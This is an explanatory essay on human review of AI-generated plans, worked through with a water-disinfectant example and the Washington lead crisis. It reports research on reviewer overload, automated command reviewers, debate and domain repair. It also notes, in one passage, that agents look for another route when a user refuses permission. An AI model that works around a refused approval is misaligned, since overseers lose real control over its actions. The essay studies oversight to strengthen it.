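Even experts struggle when they have too much to review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. They had a sample solution, but many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops didn't measure how many mistakes the specialists caught.

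Faas and colleagues also describe an earlier theory of oversight, in which an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. On this account, reviewers may not look at a plan because they are tired or because they see no point in the task. A tired reviewer might need a break or fewer requests, while an unmotivated one might need evidence that objections change something.

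The explanations can also overlap. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, hypothesizes that when supervision is demanding, people approve code they don't fully understand, and leaves this for others to test. If the hypothesis is right, some of what looks like missing knowledge is a lack of time to read.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by following up on every missed fault. The researchers would point to the faulty step and ask the reviewer what was wrong with it. A reviewer who could answer had known enough but hadn't looked closely. If the reviewer couldn't answer, the researchers would say exactly what the step would do. If the fault then became obvious, the plan had made it hard to see. Otherwise, the reviewer had lacked the knowledge to recognize it.

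### Changes that might help

Results from He and colleagues suggest that editing, the most obvious way to give people control, works best when someone has already found a fault. One alternative is to make people examine a plan's assumptions before they approve it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to pick a step and say what the AI system had assumed in choosing it, either in their own words or by selecting from a list. A second group had to identify the most important step and imagine what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked to continue.

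Asking about assumptions was the most effective way to reduce overreliance on faulty plans, and it didn't make the work feel more demanding. Participants considered the "what if" exercise more helpful, even though it was less effective. Combining the two exercises seemed to add nothing and may have made matters worse. For the water plan, asking about assumptions might lead the council member to write "assumes that everyone drinks the water", which could remind her of the dialysis clinic.

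Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tried displaying an agent's assumptions. In their second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

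People who missed a fault often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because sensible steps can still produce a wrong answer if the agent carries one out badly. But each summary came with different questions, so the list's questions may have been easier. The researchers then built a new display around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. It helped them find faults faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed a fault were more confident that the agent was right.

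Another approach is to ask for fewer approvals and save people's attention for decisions that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. Routine requests in the second system use up the attention the person needs for a dangerous one, even though referring more actions sounds safer.

Automated checks can take over some of the routine work. In Anthropic's test, its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. Such a reviewer looks for actions that are destructive or outside the agent's permitted area, so it might allow "switch the disinfectant" even if the plan's chemistry was wrong.

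Choosing which cases to send to a person also depends on how well the system can identify its own likely mistakes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that audit medical records. Two agents had nearly the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, the first needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. The audits had known answers, and the calculation assumes a model of the human reviewer, so it doesn't show how accurate real reviewers would be.

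Asking for fewer approvals is also safer if people can undo mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends adding checkpoints that let developers reverse an agent's actions and asking people to confirm the goal before work starts. The town could reverse a change to a pumping schedule within hours, but it couldn't undo the harm from lead that people had already drunk. The council member should therefore spend more time on the disinfectant.

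When she does object, the system has to address her reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when a user refuses permission. If she rejected one supplier's ammonia feed because she was worried about switching at all, a planner might just find another supplier.

Reviewers could be trained on plans with known faults, though there seems to be no published test of this for AI plans. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans. A utility could occasionally give council members a plan that schedules the switch before the feed is ready, then tell them whether they caught the mistake. It would also have to record how often they objected to sound plans. Such tests might keep members alert and would show how many faults of that kind they catch. But practice with wrong dates probably wouldn't help them notice that a plan had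 left out the town's lead pipes.

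## What happens when the model behind the plan is incomplete

A plan can pass every check against its domain model and still fail, because a domain model always leaves something out. Nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to succeed, which John McCarthy called the qualification problem in *Circumscription*. For example, crossing a river by rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and match in size. Anyone can think of further requirements, and a rule that stated them all would be almost impossible to use.

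People and programs therefore jump to the conclusion that nothing else will get in the way. Circumscription, McCarthy's formal version of this jump, lets a program conclude that the only things that can prevent an action are those whose existence follows from its facts. If those facts don't imply that an oar is broken, the program concludes that the boat will work. A new fact, such as a leak, can overturn that conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic adding premises never overturns a conclusion.

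McCarthy's main example is a puzzle about getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat that seats two. Someone who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream has missed the point, because a puzzle by convention contains only what it mentions. A real riverbank might well have a bridge, so McCarthy would treat its absence there as a hypothesis.

Planning software normally treats the conditions it is given as complete, as people do when solving a puzzle. The table for the town's water plan lists two preconditions for switching the disinfectant, so the software assumes there are no others. A proof that the plan is valid therefore applies only to the water system as the table describes it, and the real pipes may differ.

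### Facts that one side has

When the council member objects to a plan, her model of the town differs from the planner's, but either model could be wrong. Suppose she says the switch can't go ahead in June because the town has no ammonia feed. If the utility installed one last month, telling her so answers her objection. An explanation is enough when only the planner's model contains everything relevant.

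Model reconciliation, which explains a plan by changing the person's model, usually assumes this situation. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) uses it to explain why a planning problem has no solution, again by updating the person's model. This seems especially risky if the planner's model is the incomplete one, because a missing option can make a solvable problem look impossible. If the planner reported that no plan fits the budget, the council member might accept this and never mention that the next town sells treated water.

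Even the system from Tang and colleagues, which learns what the person believes, requires the person and the planner to share a vocabulary. If the planner has no term for a dialysis clinic, the council member cannot state her objection in the dialogue.

### Repairing the planner's model

In the clinic case, the planner's model has to change. Researchers call such corrections domain repair, and one version works from examples. Someone supplies plans that should work and plans that should fail, and marks the action where each failure should occur. A program then adds or removes preconditions and effects until every plan works or fails as specified. This could suit a non-expert, who may find it easier to recognise a bad plan than to write a rule in a planning language.

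The council member might supply two examples:

- Install the feed, fit filters at the clinic, switch the disinfectant. This should work.
- Install the feed, switch the disinfectant. This should fail at the switch.

Making "the clinic has filters" a precondition of the switch satisfies both examples. But suppose that in the planner's model, fitting the filters also makes it true that a van is at the clinic. Requiring a van there before the switch would then satisfy both too. A program that looks for the smallest repair can't choose between these preconditions, since each is a single change. To rule out the van requirement, she would need another example, in which someone drives a van to the clinic but doesn't fit the filters, and the switch should still fail.

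A language model might avoid the mistake by taking the names into account. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested 15 models on 12 planning domains that earlier researchers had damaged by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. They scored the models' repairs against the true corrections using F₁, which combines the share of proposed changes that were right with the share of needed changes that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

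| Method | Information supplied | F₁ | Examples satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | domain and examples | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2 | domain only | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | domain and examples | 0.82 | 92% |

The language models were much better at finding the intended correction, but their repairs didn't always satisfy the examples, as the conventional program's do by design. On one domain, the two language-model settings in the table each produced repairs that satisfied only 6% of the examples. The domains are also public, so the models may have seen the originals in training. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest using a language model to rank the possible repairs and a conventional program to guarantee that the result satisfies the examples, but they haven't built this yet.

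The repairs in this experiment could use only facts that the domain already had names for. That would be enough if the water model had a fact called "the clinic has filters" but lacked a link between that fact and the switch. If the clinic appears nowhere in the model, someone has to add it before this kind of repair can begin. Random damage is probably a poor imitation of human forgetfulness in this respect, since an engineer who forgets about dialysis tends to leave out the whole subject rather than a single line.

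### Facts that neither side has

Domain repair needs someone who knows that a plan should fail, and in the case of the lead pipes nobody does. Let *K*ₚ be the set of facts the planner has and *K*ₒ the set the overseer has. Whatever they can prove to each other has to follow from the two sets together:

*K*ₚ ∪ *K*ₒ

If the release of lead doesn't follow from these facts, no discussion limited to them can establish it, however long or well designed. The two participants may still discover something neither had thought of by combining a fact one has with a fact the other has.

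A debate adds the opponent's facts to those of the planner and the judge, but an opponent built from the same model as the planner has nearly the same facts. Suppose the planner overlooks 20% of the things that matter to its plans. If the opponent overlooked the same share independently, both would miss only 4%. If it missed 90% of what the planner missed, both would miss 18%. The judge would also get no warning, because both systems could honestly agree that the plan is sound. With an obfuscated argument, the opponent can at least report that there is a fault.

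Language models complicate this because they can have information that they don't use. A current model was probably trained on text about lead in Washington's water, even if its plan for the town doesn't mention lead. The council member can't tell from the plan whether the model lacks the fact or failed to apply it, but a question might prompt the model to mention it.

### Planning with a list of possible errors

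Engineers sometimes suspect that a model is wrong but can't confirm it. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, study planners that can take such suspicions into account. An earlier paper by Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, sets out the method using the example of a robot whose gripper may have an internal fault, in which case it can pick up only light balls. The engineer lists "the ball is light" as a *possible* precondition of picking up a ball and gives it a weight, the estimated probability that it is real. Without an estimate, the weight is one half. Engineers can list possible effects in the same way.

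Each item on the list is either real or not, so *K* items give 2ᴷ possible models of the world. The robustness of a plan *π* is the total probability of the models in which it reaches the goal:

*R*(*π*) = Σ Pr(*D*ᵢ), summed over every model *D*ᵢ in which *π* reaches the goal

To get the probability of each model, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the items are independent and multiply their probabilities.

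Suppose the water plan now has its steps in the right order, with the ammonia feed installed before the switch. The goal is for the town to use chloramine and have safe water. The engineer lists two possibilities: clinics may need filters before the switch (probability 0.5), and the ammonia may feed bacteria in the pipes and make the water unsafe (probability 0.2). Each may be true or false, so there are four possible models.

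| Clinics need filters first | Ammonia feeds bacteria | Probability | Original plan | Plan with filters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | succeeds | succeeds |
| yes | no | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | fails | succeeds |
| no | yes | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | fails | fails |
| yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | fails | fails |

The original plan succeeds only in the first model, so its robustness is 0.40. If the council member asks what will happen to the dialysis clinic, and the utility responds by adding a step to fit filters before the switch, the plan also succeeds in the second model and its robustness rises to 0.80. She doesn't need to know any chemistry to ask this. If the answer were instead that clinics don't need new filters, the original plan's robustness would also be 0.80, and the town would save the cost of the filters.

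The robustness figure alone doesn't distinguish failures that would cause a delay from failures that could kill someone, and a council comparing two plans would want to know the difference. The method assumes that an action whose preconditions don't hold has no effect and that the plan continues without it, but a real switch would go ahead and harm the patients.

Lead isn't on the list, and the method's definition assumes that an unlisted fact doesn't affect any action and isn't changed by any. The plan's robustness is therefore 0.80 whether the town's pipes are lead or plastic. If the utility also found a way to control the bacteria, robustness would reach 1.00, but the plan would still release lead.

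McCarthy raised a similar objection to using probabilities for the river puzzle. He argued that people don't usually consider a bridge or a sea monster, let alone estimate how likely it is. The engineer could add a catch-all item, "something else goes wrong", with a probability of 0.1. That would lower robustness from 0.80 to 0.72, a more realistic figure, but it wouldn't help anyone work out what to check. The catch-all would be more useful if the engineer based its probability on how often earlier changes to water treatment had gone wrong in unforeseen ways.

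Programs can also draw on past experience. The system in *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) generates a set of candidate models and looks for the plan most likely to succeed across them. In 2017, Nguyen and colleagues extended their planner to learn from records of plans that had worked. Such records could help with the lead problem only if they came from places with lead pipes where someone had measured the lead.

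A longer list is also only a partial answer. Twenty items give more than a million possible models, and the 2017 article proves that calculating robustness exactly belongs to a class of counting problems with no known fast solution. The larger difficulty is that somebody has to think of each item.

### Lead in Washington's water

On 1 November 2000, chloramine replaced chlorine in the drinking water of Washington, D.C. The Washington Aqueduct, run by the US Army Corps of Engineers, treated the water, and the District of Columbia Water and Sewer Authority (WASA) delivered it. WASA said the change was meant to reduce chlorine by-products that may cause cancer, because federal standards were becoming stricter. The by-products fell significantly, so the plan met its stated goal.

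WASA served about 130,000 homes. Adler (2004), in *Lead*, gives an estimate that 18% of them had lead service pipes, which connect a house to the water main. Federal rules required a utility of this size to test at least 100 taps every six months. The utility had to act if more than 10% of the samples contained over 15 parts per billion (ppb) of lead, according to GAO's *District of Columbia's Drinking Water* (2005).

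Accounts differ on how clear the early signs were. *Elevated Lead in Drinking Water in Washington, DC, 2003–2004* describes an initial rise that was small and within the limit, so people didn't recognise its significance. It also dates the change of disinfectant to 2002, which conflicts with WASA's notice. The campaign group NRDC, in its *Lead Coalition Report*, says there were alarming increases as early as 2000 and 2001 and that the agencies failed to respond.

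An independent investigation that WASA commissioned in 2004, summarised in *Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009), suggests that the test results understated the problem. Between 2001 and 2003, the utility left out five samples with high lead levels, which kept it within the federal limit. Some samples were taken after the tap had been flushed, which clears out the standing water that the test is meant to measure. When WASA did notify the public, it put the warning in a glossy brochure about lead from all sources, which didn't make clear that lead levels had recently jumped.

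Tests in the summer of 2003 found high lead levels in more than 4,000 homes, but most residents had no way of knowing until local media reported the results in January 2004, more than three years after the switch. Hundreds of homes had levels above 300 ppb, and a few homes and one school had levels above 5,000 ppb. At the peak in early 2004, 68% of 6,170 tested addresses were above 15 ppb.

Finding the cause took longer. In May, WASA (2004) announced that samples from April and May pointed to chloramine as the probable main factor. The treatment plant began adding a corrosion inhibitor in August, but lead levels reported the following January were still over the limit. In January 2006, WASA's *District Drinking Water Meets Federal Requirements for Lead Levels* reported that 92% of the latest samples were at or below 15 ppb.

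People disagreed even longer about the harm. Early studies found no link between the tap water and high levels of lead in children's blood. In 2009, the engineer Marc Edwards and the paediatrician Dana Best compared infants and toddlers before and after the switch and found one. Edwards told Renner that the contamination had affected at least "many hundreds of kids".

The tests found lead in the water before anyone had explained where it came from. The plan failed because it left out a fact about chemistry, but residents kept drinking the water partly because of how officials handled test results they already had.

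Lead contamination has also followed other changes meant to improve water. Renner describes children poisoned by lead in two North Carolina cities where utilities had changed the chemical that clears cloudy water, and lead-contaminated tap water in Maine after a system was installed to remove arsenic. Miranda, Kim and colleagues (2006) analysed 7,270 records from another part of North Carolina in *Changes in Blood Lead Levels Associated with Use of Chloramines*, and concluded that switching to chloramine may raise children's blood lead levels, with a smaller effect in newer housing.

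An engineer can therefore add lead to the list today. If lead were assigned a probability of 0.3, the robustness of the water plan with filters would fall from 0.80 to 0.56, giving the utility a reason to consider a corrosion inhibitor. US regulators also began requiring utilities to get approval for significant treatment changes in late 2007, so a reviewer can ask about lead before the change is made.

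### Looking for what nobody has listed

To find something she and the planner have both missed, the council member has to bring in information that neither of them has. She can start by asking who and what else the plan affects. She could list much of what water passes through between the treatment plant and a glass, such as mains, service pipes, solder and taps, and then ask a plumber about each. She could also ask which other towns have made the same change and what went wrong there, which in 2026 should lead her to Washington.

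Such questions can turn up any fact already known to someone the council member can ask, but they wouldn't help the first town to encounter a new problem. "There is no known effect on the pipes" may mean that researchers looked and found nothing or that nobody looked, so she should ask which. There is also always another question to ask. In McCarthy's puzzle, the man who suggested a bridge goes on to suggest a helicopter, and then objects to the boat because a sea monster might swallow it. It therefore makes sense for her to begin with whatever the water touches.

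Predictions recorded before the switch can expose an error in the model before anyone can identify it. They have to cover more than the plan's goal. In Washington, a forecast that by-products would fall would have come true without revealing the rise in lead. The planner's unstated assumption is that the switch affects nothing else. The council member can ask it to turn that assumption into forecasts, for example that lead, copper and iron at the tap, the colour of the water and the number of complaints will stay within their usual range. If lead rises above that range, the model is wrong somewhere, even if it takes months to find out where.

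A forecast is useful only if somebody measures the result. Washington had lead measurements because federal law required them, and a harm that no law covered might have gone unnoticed for longer. The council should also decide beforehand which homes to test and how, so nobody can drop an inconvenient sample later.

A small trial can reveal effects that aren't in anyone's model if it includes the conditions that produce them. If 18% of homes have lead pipes, a trial in 10 randomly chosen homes has a 14% chance of including none of them. With 20 homes, the chance is about 2%. For a problem that affects one home in 100, even a trial in 100 homes would miss it 37% of the time. Choosing old houses would catch lead more reliably, but only someone who already suspected the pipes would think to do that.

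A trial that ended in February might also look safe only because lead dissolves less readily in cold water. Going back to chlorine wouldn't undo the harm from lead, so a safer first trial would be to run the new water through old pipes dug up from the town. But that trial wouldn't show how the new water affects the dialysis clinic's patients, because those pipes wouldn't supply them.

A stopping rule commits the utility in advance to halt or reverse the change if a measurement passes a set limit. This can prevent people from explaining away a bad result, though it doesn't reveal anything by itself. The federal lead rule worked somewhat like this, but it had weaknesses. A utility could comply while 9% of the homes it sampled had hazardous levels. Leaving out a few samples could also change the result. If 12 of 100 samples are high, the utility is over the limit, but if it drops five of the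 high ones, only 7 of the remaining 95 (7.4%) are high and it passes. The chair of WASA's board at the time complained that the rule had focused everyone on "how to achieve a passing score".

A stricter limit would catch a real problem sooner but also cause more false alarms. Suppose 5% of homes had high lead before the switch and nothing has changed. Tests of 100 random homes would give more than 10 high results about 1% of the time, and more than 7 about 13% of the time. For lead, a pause is probably justified even if the alarm turns out to be false, especially if a second round of tests can show within weeks whether the problem is real.

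The council member can ask for such a rule without understanding corrosion, but she needs to find out whether the utility could follow it. If the utility sells its chlorine equipment the week after the switch, it won't be able to switch back.
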